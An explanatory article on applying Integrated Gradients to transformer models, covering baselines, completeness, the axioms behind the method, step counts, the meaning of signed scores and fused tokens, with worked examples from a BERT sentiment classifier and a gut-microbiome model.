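# Integrated Gradients for transformers: signed attributions, fused tokens and the choice of baseline

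## What does it mean to attribute a transformer's output to its input?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a measurement) a number for how much it contributed to the output. Integrated Gradients (IG) is one of the best known. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it for neural networks in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a chemistry model.

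Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models, and researchers also train them on tables and biological data. Applying Integrated Gradients to a transformer takes some care because the model converts words or measurements into vectors, sometimes combines several sources into one vector, and mixes the vectors many times before producing an output.

### From a review to a score

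Suppose a version of BERT, a text transformer (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and is given the review "Wonderful acting, dull plot." The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. All later computation in the model uses these vectors.

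BERT also places an extra token, [CLS] (for "classification"), in front of every input. This token corresponds to no word in the review. The model uses its position to gather information about the whole text.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a model built around attention, the step that moves information between tokens. In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. To update the [CLS] position, it takes the dot product of the [CLS] query with each token's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides these dot products by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies a softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to one. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights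 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results to get what [CLS] receives from the other tokens and from itself.

Every other token goes through the same procedure with its own query. The smaller BERT runs twelve of these computations in parallel in each of its twelve layers, and after each round of attention a small network processes every position separately. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from "plot", "wonderful" and the other tokens. An explanation in terms of the words therefore has to trace the output back to the input embeddings.

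For classification, the model uses only the final vector at the [CLS] position. An output layer multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per class, which gives each class a raw score called a logit. A logit can be any real number. Suppose our review gets logits of 1.4 for "positive" and 0.9 for "negative". A softmax turns these into probabilities of 62% and 38%. The difference between the two logits, 0.5, is called the logit margin. It is a convenient target for an explanation because it is a single number that is above zero exactly when "positive" is the more probable class.

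The [CLS] vector becomes a meaningful representation of a sentence only after the model is fine-tuned, that is, trained further on the task at hand, as Devlin and colleagues point out. Even then, it lacks useful context that other tokens and intermediate layers hold, as Behrendt and colleagues showed in a result included in the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). This matters more for accuracy than for attribution, because an attribution method like IG treats everything between the embeddings and the score as one function, whatever route the information takes through it.

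### Gradients

A gradient is the change in a function's output per small change in one of its inputs. If raising one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "dull" by 0.01 lowers the logit margin by 0.03, the gradient for that number is about −3. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so gradient methods for text work on their embeddings. Standard software computes the gradients for all the embedding numbers in one backward pass through the network.

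In a linear model, each feature's gradient is its coefficient, which is the same for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people who debug linear models regularly multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. The natural equivalent for a neural network is the gradient times the feature value, but this is only a starting point because the gradient changes with the input. The gradient at the review describes the effect of small changes to that review, while one usually wants to know the full contribution of the words. IG averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each number's average gradient by the change in that number.

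### Compared with what?

An attribution is defined relative to a reference input, called the baseline. Let F be the model, x₁ to xₙ the features of the input x, and x′ the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution of F(x) *relative to x′* as a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction. They include x′ because people who blame something on a cause at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image to represent the absence of the cause.

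Ordinary explanations have the same structure. According to the social science research reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), people explain why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. They may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open the door. "Because the room was hot" answers the first question but not the other two.

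With a model, the effect is numerical. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a toy hiring model for a removal company. The model outputs 1 if an applicant is male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. If an applicant is both, how much did each feature contribute to the output?

- Compared with an applicant who is neither, the output rises from 0 to 1. Neither feature could have raised it alone, so each gets 0.5.
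- Compared with a man who is a poor lifter, only the lifting is different, and it gets the whole 1. Being male gets nothing.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, obtain the same two results from IG with the function x₁ × x₂, the algebraic form of this hiring rule. They regard both as valid because each is correct for its own comparison.

One can also compare the applicant with many reference applicants and average the results. Merrick and Taly do this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In their example, nine out of ten applicants are male. If the reference is a random applicant from this pool, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because most of the comparisons are with other men. If the reference is equally likely to be any of the four combinations of the two features, each feature gets 0.375. Someone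 checking the model for sex discrimination would get quite different impressions from these two results, although the model and the applicant are the same. So a table of attributions is hard to interpret without its baseline, and arguably isn't an explanation.

Attribution scores describe how this model's output changes between the baseline and the input, given the patterns it learned in training. Using a baseline doesn't make them claims about cause and effect in the world. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, they found that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The attribution was informative because it accurately reflected the model's rule, even though the rule makes no sense.

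### Why a user may want a sign

In the earlier example, "Wonderful acting, dull plot.", the margin is 0.5. If the margin at the baseline is 0, IG's scores add up to the difference, 0.5. They might be +2.0 for "wonderful", −1.6 for "dull" and +0.1 for everything else together. (The numbers are invented.) The signs show that the margin is small because a strong push towards "positive" and a slightly weaker one towards "negative" almost cancel. Without the signs, the scores would still show that these two words matter most, but not why the classifier was nearly undecided.

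Readers can't always infer the missing signs from the meaning of the words, as they could with this review. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a hostile film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". Several of the attribution methods it compared highlighted "positive" or a nearby word and tended to miss the whole phrase. A reader who saw only "positive" highlighted in a negative review would have to guess whether the model had processed the phrase correctly, or had counted the word as praise and made its prediction for other reasons. A signed score for the word would help distinguish these cases.

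Negative scores are also too common to ignore. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), a study of language models that defer to their users, reports IG scores for 2.44 million tokens, about half of them negative. The most negative tokens were overwhelmingly punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of". A negative score therefore does not always mark a counter-argument that a human would recognise.

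Attention weights are the usual alternative for explaining a transformer, since the model already computes them for every prediction. They are never negative, so their sign can't show whether a token counted for or against the prediction. They also tend to highlight unexpected tokens. In a sentiment classification comparison in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), IG highlighted adjectives and negations, while a method that combines attention weights across layers often favoured punctuation and the [CLS] token.

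### Tokens with more than one part

Each of BERT's input vectors is the sum of a word's embedding and two other vectors. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so it would treat "dull acting, wonderful plot" the same as our review. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding to each word's embedding a second vector of the same length that depends only on the word's position. BERT does the same with position vectors that it learns, and adds a third vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two texts. The vector that enters the first layer for "dull" therefore combines the word, its position and its text in the same 768 numbers. A vector built from several sources in this way is a fused token.

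In text this rarely troubles anyone, because people want a score for the word and have little interest in its position. It becomes a practical matter in models of measurements. BiomeGPT is a transformer for the bacteria and other microbes of the human gut. Some earlier microbiome models kept only the rank order of the microbes in a sample and threw away the amounts, according to the review *Multi‐omics–driven precision medicine*, whereas BiomeGPT's tokens include abundance. Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, rebuilt a model of this type to tell people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. Each token is a sum,

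T = S + A,

where S is an embedding for the species and A is an embedding for how much of it the sample contains. A small network produces A from the abundance, which comes sorted into numbered bins. A sample becomes a sequence of 1,662 such tokens, one per species, with a [CLS] token in front. There are no position vectors, as microbes in a gut have no order. Out of the final [CLS] vector come two logits, one for the disease and one for "healthy", and the quantity to explain is the margin between them.

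The two kinds of fused token have the same form but differ in which part varies between inputs. Reviews share the same position vectors and differ in their words, while gut samples share the same list of species and differ in their abundances. S is therefore like a column heading in a table, and A is like the entry below it. A species that is missing from a sample still has a token, made from its usual S and a learned vector for zero abundance in place of A. Nelson compares this design to FT-Transformer, a model for ordinary tables by Gorishniy and colleagues, which makes the token for a numerical column by adding a fixed vector for the column to a vector for its value.

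Signed scores from such a model raise three questions. The first is what the sign means. A positive score means that the output went up, but its meaning depends on which output is measured and what starting value it is compared with. The second is how to treat a fused token, since a single score for T could be credit for the species, its abundance or both. The third is which baseline to use. In the gut model, a vector of zeros, the obvious candidate for "no information", removes the species along with its abundance, and it is not what the model receives when a species is absent.

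## How does Integrated Gradients compute its scores?

A feature can matter a great deal to an output and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one ReLU, a common unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. After that it stays at 1, because 1 − x is negative and the ReLU returns zero. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and x should get all the credit for that difference because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is the gradient times the feature value.

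IG averages the gradient from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1.

### The formula

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the IG score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

α is the fraction of the distance covered along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. All features change in proportion, so at α = 0.5 each one is halfway between its baseline value and its input value.

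The fraction in brackets is the gradient for feature i at that point on the line. The integral runs from α = 0 to α = 1, an interval of length one, so it equals the average of these gradients, called the path-averaged gradient. The factor in front, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is the displacement, the feature's change from the baseline. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline has zero displacement, so it always scores zero.

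In a text transformer, the features in the formula are the embedding numbers, so BERT-base yields 768 scores per token. Adding these scores gives one score for the token. The points between the baseline and the input are blends of embeddings that don't match any actual word, but the model can still compute an output and a gradient for them.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the property that the scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in g is the integral of its slope:

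F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

As α increases, every feature moves at once, each at a speed equal to its displacement. The chain rule therefore splits the slope into one term per feature:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

Integrating each term separately gives exactly the IG score of each feature, so the scores sum to the change in output.

We can therefore treat the scores as shares of a total and add them up over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, such as a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

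The proof needs F to be reasonably smooth, but a ReLU has no gradient at its corner. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore required only that F be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase satisfies both and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. They repair the proof by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep it can get, and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line itself.

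According to Lerma and Lucas, common deep networks meet the first condition. The second can fail for a function like max(x₁, x₂), which has a crease wherever x₁ = x₂. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that crease, so IG is undefined for that line. A line is unlikely to follow a crease for any distance when each token's embedding has hundreds of real-valued dimensions.

### A worked example

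The function F = x₁x₂ − x₃ equals 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 at the input (2, 1, 1), so there is a change of 1 to divide among the three variables. The straight line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (2α, α, α) for α from 0 to 1.

The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages 0.5. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1. The gradient for x₃ is −1 everywhere.

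| Feature | Displacement | Path-averaged gradient | IG score | Gradient at the input | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| x₃ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | | 1 | | 3 |

The IG scores sum to 1, as they should. Gradient times input gives a total of 3 because it counts the whole product x₁x₂, which is worth 2, once for x₁ and again for x₂. A different baseline would give different IG scores.

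*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that when F is a product of powers of the displacements, IG divides F's value in proportion to the exponents, which gives a quick way to check results like this. In x₁x₂ both exponents are 1, so each feature gets half of the 2. The paper's own example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a zero baseline and both features equal to 2. The value is 2¹⁰¹, and IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁. The Shapley value, used in the hiring example, gives each feature half, which the paper calls naive given the structure of the function.

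### Computing the integral in steps

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum. The version in the original paper divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ [∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ].

In practice, one builds the m intermediate inputs, runs each through the model, computes the gradients with a backward pass, averages them and multiplies the average by the displacements. This requires no changes to the model.

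Approximating the integral with a sum introduces an error. In the worked example with m = 4, the sampled values of α are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625 instead of the true 0.5. The scores are 1.25, 1.25 and −1, for a total of 1.5. The actual change in output is 1, so the convergence gap, the difference between the two, is 0.5. With m = 50, the scores are 1.02, 1.02 and −1, and the gap is 0.04.

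The score of x₃ is exact in both cases because its gradient never changes. The error comes from gradients that change between one sampled point and the next. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives an approximate bound on this error for sums that sample the start of each step. The bound is half the sum, over all steps, of the integrand's rate of change times the squared step length. In the worked example, the integrand for the whole output is 4α − 1. Its rate of change is 4, so the bound for m equal steps is 2/m, which equals the gap at both m = 4 and m = 50. The paper also gives an algorithm that places the sampled points to minimize the bound.

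Measuring the convergence gap requires only the scores and the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of the whole output. The gap therefore checks the numerical integration and doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible.

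Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the gap every time and to use more steps if it is too large. For a translation network they needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they thought was because the network is highly nonlinear.

More recent work on language models tends to use step counts near the upper end of that range. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. For the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the gap hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. The number can also vary within a single analysis. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 different reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other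 five. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. A default of 50 steps may well be too few for a large transformer, and checking the gap will usually reveal this.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at the formula by writing down properties that any attribution method should have, which they called axioms, and looking for a method that had them. They took this approach because none of the empirical tests that they could think of could distinguish between a faulty attribution method, a faulty model, and the effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs.

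Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient failed this requirement in the ReLU example. Completeness guarantees it, because the score of the single feature that changed must equal the whole difference in output. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

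Implementation invariance requires that two networks which give the same output for every input also get the same scores. This sounds too obvious to need stating, but some well-known methods violate it. Consider these two networks from the original paper:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, but f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. Both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, an older method, works backward through the network unit by unit and replaces each gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It gives the same scores as IG for f, but 2 and −1 for g. The chain rule holds for gradients but not in general for these ratios, so DeepLIFT's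 scores can depend on how the network is implemented.

Linearity requires that if F = a·F₁ + b·F₂, the scores for F are the same weighted sum of the scores for F₁ and F₂. A logit margin is one logit minus another, so its scores are the first logit's scores minus the second's.

Symmetry requires x₁ and x₂ to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the model's output and x₁ equals x₂ in both the input and the baseline. For example, if a model depends only on x₁ + x₂, the two features should get equal scores when both go from 0 to 1.

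### Sharing costs

Economists had studied the same problem long before IG. Suppose several towns must split the cost of a shared waterworks, and a function gives the total cost for any combination of demands. The method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, now named after them, amounts to scaling up all demands from zero together and charging each town its marginal cost along the way. IG does the same calculation, with a model's output as the cost and the features as the towns. It also lets the user choose the baseline, which is fixed at zero demand in the cost-sharing problem.

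Shapley-Shubik, another cost-sharing method and the basis of the Shapley values in the hiring example, switches features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. It often gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, for example on x₁x₂ − x₃.

Integrated Gradients (IG) and Shapley-Shubik give different scores for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. On that line x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁, and IG gives x₁ the entire change of 1 and x₂ nothing. Shapley-Shubik changes one feature at a time and averages over the two possible orders. In both orders the output stays at 0 until the second feature changes, so the feature that changes last gets all the credit, and each feature averages 0.5.

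Both answers are reasonable. The first feature limits the output, and raising x₂ from 2 to 3 did not change it. But the output would have stayed at 0 if x₂ had stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Their objections to Shapley-Shubik for deep networks are practical. The number of orders is astronomical for an image with 10,000 pixels, and switching features one at a time creates mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

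### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A proof that only one method can satisfy the axioms would be a good reason to trust that method over the others.

The original paper offered such an argument in two parts. IG follows a straight line, but one could integrate gradients along any other path from baseline to input. Every such path method satisfies completeness, so the path affects only how the total is divided among the inputs. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the path is drawn inside the unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under it and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two scores always sum to 1, and a straight line gives 0.5 each.

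The argument had two parts, and both were wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, a claim that Sundararajan and colleagues took from a 2004 theorem on cost sharing. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) disputes the first. The theorem does not carry over from the cost-sharing literature, because the functions studied there differ from deep networks in ways that matter to it. As a result, the four axioms allow paths that double back. Suppose the path for x₁x₂ first goes once around the unit square, raising x₁, raising x₂, lowering x₁ and lowering x₂, and then takes the diagonal to (1, 1). The scores are −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. They sum to 1 and satisfy all four axioms, but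 a negative score for x₁ makes no sense, because raising x₁ never lowers the output in the square.

An additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules this out. It says that if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. The remaining methods then either follow a path on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value, or average over several such paths. Shapley-Shubik, the main alternative to IG, is one of these averages, so the corrected result still allows both methods.

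Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the second part. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so the path may curve when the values differ. They constructed a path that is straight whenever the axiom applies and curved in other cases. They admit that this path is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

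Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later showed that IG is the only single-path method without backtracking that satisfies both the symmetry axiom and an axiom about units. The units axiom says that converting an input to different units, such as a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match should leave the scores unchanged. Changing units can turn every feature's baseline value into 0 and its input value into 1, so the path must have the same shape whatever the original values were. After this change, all features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so the symmetry axiom applies to every pair of them. They must therefore all move in step, which makes the path a straight line.

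Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other results show that IG is the only attribution method of any kind, not just the only path method, that satisfies certain axioms, but these axioms are less familiar. One of them, proportionality, requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This is a natural rule for investors who pool their money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less compelling for machine learning, and they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

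IG is therefore still the only method that satisfies each of these sets of axioms, but its uniqueness no longer follows from requirements that nearly everyone would accept.

### Is completeness worth demanding?

One can also reject the axioms themselves. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post by an AI safety organisation, defends IG as a "decent" way to measure how strongly features inside a network affect one another. Its case rests on the four axioms above and a fifth, that the method should behave sensibly when one rotates the coordinates of a layer. The individual coordinates of a layer have no special meaning, so this is an attractive requirement. (The argument starts from the same 2004 theorem, and so needs non-decreasing positivity or something like it as well.)

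A commenter on the post asked why anyone should care about the derivative at the baseline, and wrote that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want". The commenter argued that there may be no sensible way to divide an outcome completely among its causes, in neural networks or anywhere else. Someone replied that completeness keeps the scores properly normalised, and that numbers without any such bound hardly count as attributions. The person replying wasn't especially confident about this, and pointed out that the post's title described IG only as decent.

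An obvious alternative to IG is ablation, which resets one feature to its baseline value and measures how much the output changes. In the worked example, x₁x₂ − x₃, resetting either x₁ or x₂ alone lowers the output by 2, and resetting x₃ raises it by 1. The ablation scores are therefore +2, +2 and −1, which sum to 3 although the output changed by only 1 from baseline to input. Each ablation score still correctly predicts the effect of resetting that feature alone, whereas the IG scores of +1, +1 and −1 do not all do so.

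The product x₁x₂ needs both of its factors, and IG gives each of them half the credit by a convention that no experiment can verify. Completeness is useful when the scores have to add up to a total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how the whole amount came about. Someone who only wants to know whether a word mattered doesn't need completeness and may be better off with ablation.

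Ablating a single feature takes much less compute than IG, because it needs one extra run of the model where IG needs hundreds. With many features, IG can take less, because each backward pass gives the gradients for all of them at once. In the gut model, ablating the 1,662 species tokens one by one takes 1,662 runs per sample, while IG with 300 steps takes 300 forward and 300 backward passes, however many tokens there are.

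## What does a positive or negative score mean?

A positive IG score means that, on balance, changing a feature from its baseline value to its actual value pushed the model's output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. The same word in the same text can score positive in one analysis and negative in another, because the sign depends on which output one explains, how one combines the numbers in a token's embedding, and which path and baseline one uses.

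### Which output?

Suppose the word "acting" in our film review scores +2 on the logit for "positive" and +3 on the logit for "negative". It raised both logits, but it raised the "negative" one more, so by linearity its score on the logit margin is 2 − 3 = −1. Someone who explained only the "positive" logit would report the word as evidence for a positive review, although it moved the model towards "negative".

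A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A logit can therefore rise while the probability of its class falls, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They encountered this problem with GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100. One method in their comparison, AttnLRP, passes the output back through the layers, so its token scores add up to the output. When they applied it to the raw logit, the scores had a negative sum in 99.5% of the examples and the heatmap was inverted. They fixed this by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary, or by applying the method to the difference between two logits when there was an obvious alternative.

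This problem affects IG less because its scores add up to a change in output, so an offset of −100 at both the baseline and the input cancels. An offset that varies with the input still affects the scores. For example, a word that raises every logit by 5 scores +5 on each of them, although it has no effect on the prediction. It scores 0 when IG is applied to the margin between any two logits.

A margin also makes the alternative explicit. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) explains a language model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" as the next word, after openings such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers". A positive score for "ministers" would mean that the word pushes the model towards "are", the wrong verb. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses IG in the same way to explain why a classifier prefers one class to another. It uses IG rather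 than a variance-based method because the variance-based scores are never negative, so they can't show which of the two classes each concept supports.

With three or more classes, the sign of a token's score can depend on which other class the target class is compared with. If "acting" has no effect on the logit of a third class, "neutral", its score is −1 for "positive" minus "negative" but +2 for "positive" minus "neutral". To compare a class with all the others at once, one can attribute its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class. With two classes, the log-odds equal the logit margin.

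Probabilities are another option, and Sundararajan and colleagues originally defined attribution for networks whose output lies between 0 and 1. For two classes, *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) gives the relation between the gradients:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of the logit margin.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces predictions to training examples instead of input features, describes a similar effect. The gradient of the usual training loss, the negative log-probability, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish.

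IG scores for a probability still add up to the full change in probability, but they mostly reflect the part of the path where the probability is not close to 0 or 1. If the margin rises steadily from 0 to 10 along the path, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, and about 99% of that rise happens in the first half. A feature that raises the margin in the first half and lowers it by somewhat more in the second would get a negative score for the margin but a positive score for the probability.

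*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains single logits partly to avoid these vanishing gradients, and acknowledges that doing so misses some of the ways a model suppresses an answer. For example, a word that helps a class only by lowering its rival's logit scores zero on the class's own logit. The margin between the two logits includes this effect and its gradients don't vanish, so it is the best default for a classifier. A single logit works well when the model has only one, as many two-class models do, because that logit is already the log-odds.

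Probabilities are preferable when the number itself matters to the reader, because most readers will find a change in probability easier to understand than a change in a logit. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability of each token in a language model's answer among the model's layers. When the model answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi.", the layers' scores for the first word, "The", add up to a change in probability of 0.936. Layer 15 accounts for 0.710 of this.

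Attribution work often does not distinguish explanations of logits from explanations of probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two and concluded that a study needs to define its setup clearly.

The output being explained can also change from one input to the next without anyone noticing. Most earlier studies explained the score of whichever class the model ranked first, according to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022). A positive score then means that the word pushed the model towards the class it predicted. If "dull" always pushes towards the class "negative", it will have a positive score in reviews that the model assigns to that class and a negative score in the others, and an average over all the reviews will mix the two. The paper also includes experiments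 that explain the model's loss on the correct label. Since a loss normally falls as the correct label becomes more probable, a positive score there means that the word pushed the model away from the correct answer.

### From many numbers to one

IG gives a separate score to every number in a token's embedding, but a reader wants one score per token. Adding up the coordinate scores provides this. For example, if an embedding has three coordinates that score +3, −2 and −2, the token's score is −1, which means the token lowered the output. Summing also preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to the change in output.

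Many studies instead take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Here it is √(9 + 4 + 4), or about 4.1. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect, and norms don't add up to the change in output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the norm for its IG scores on language models. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* compares the norm with the mean, which is −0.33 in this example. The mean keeps the sign and ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, but restoring completeness requires multiplying it by the number of coordinates.

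The coordinates of an embedding have no separate meaning, so the sum doesn't hide meaningful activity when large positive and negative coordinate scores cancel. How much they cancel depends on the axes used to describe the embedding. Suppose a token has two coordinates, with a displacement of (1, 1) and a path-averaged gradient of (1, −1). The coordinate scores are +1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the displacement becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −1.41). Both coordinate scores are now 0, so the norm falls to 0. The sum stays the same, as it should, because the rotation doesn't change the token or the model's response to it.

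Averaging over many inputs involves similar choices. *Contrastive Concept Importance* defines a mean signed score and a mean absolute score. A word that scores +2 in half the reviews and −2 in the other half has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 2. Reporting both shows that the word matters but its direction depends on the context. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state whether their scores are signed or absolute, and whether they normalised, clipped or aggregated them before display.

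### Cancellation along the path

A score of zero can mean that the model ignores a feature, or that it responds to the feature in both directions and the contributions cancel. For example, the function f(x) = x − x² rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient, 1 − 2x, is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second. The two halves contribute +0.25 and −0.25, so x gets a score of 0.

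To tell these cases apart, one can compute scores over segments of the path. The score of feature i between α = u and α = v is

IGᵢ[u, v] = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ᵤᵛ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

A feature's segment scores add up to its full score. Within one segment, the scores of all the features add up to the change in output over that segment. Computing the segment scores takes no extra runs of the model, because IG already computes the gradients and the software only has to store them before averaging.

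Nelson suggests using segments in the gut model to find where a species switches from supporting disease to supporting health. However, the paper's formula mistakenly multiplies the integral by the displacement over the segment instead of the full displacement, which counts the segment's length twice. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the two halves should score 0.25 and 0.75. Nelson's formula gives 0.125 and 0.375, which add up to only half the change in output.

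Segment scores also need careful interpretation because all the features change at once. Consider F = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which falls from 1 to −1 along the path, so x₁ scores +0.25 on the first half and −0.25 on the second, just as x did in x − x². But F is linear in x₁ at any fixed value of x₂, so the sign switches because x₂ grows. In the gut model, a species' score could likewise switch sign because of the other species in the sample. α also doesn't measure abundance, since the point halfway between the embeddings for abundance 0 and abundance 50 need not be the embedding for 25.

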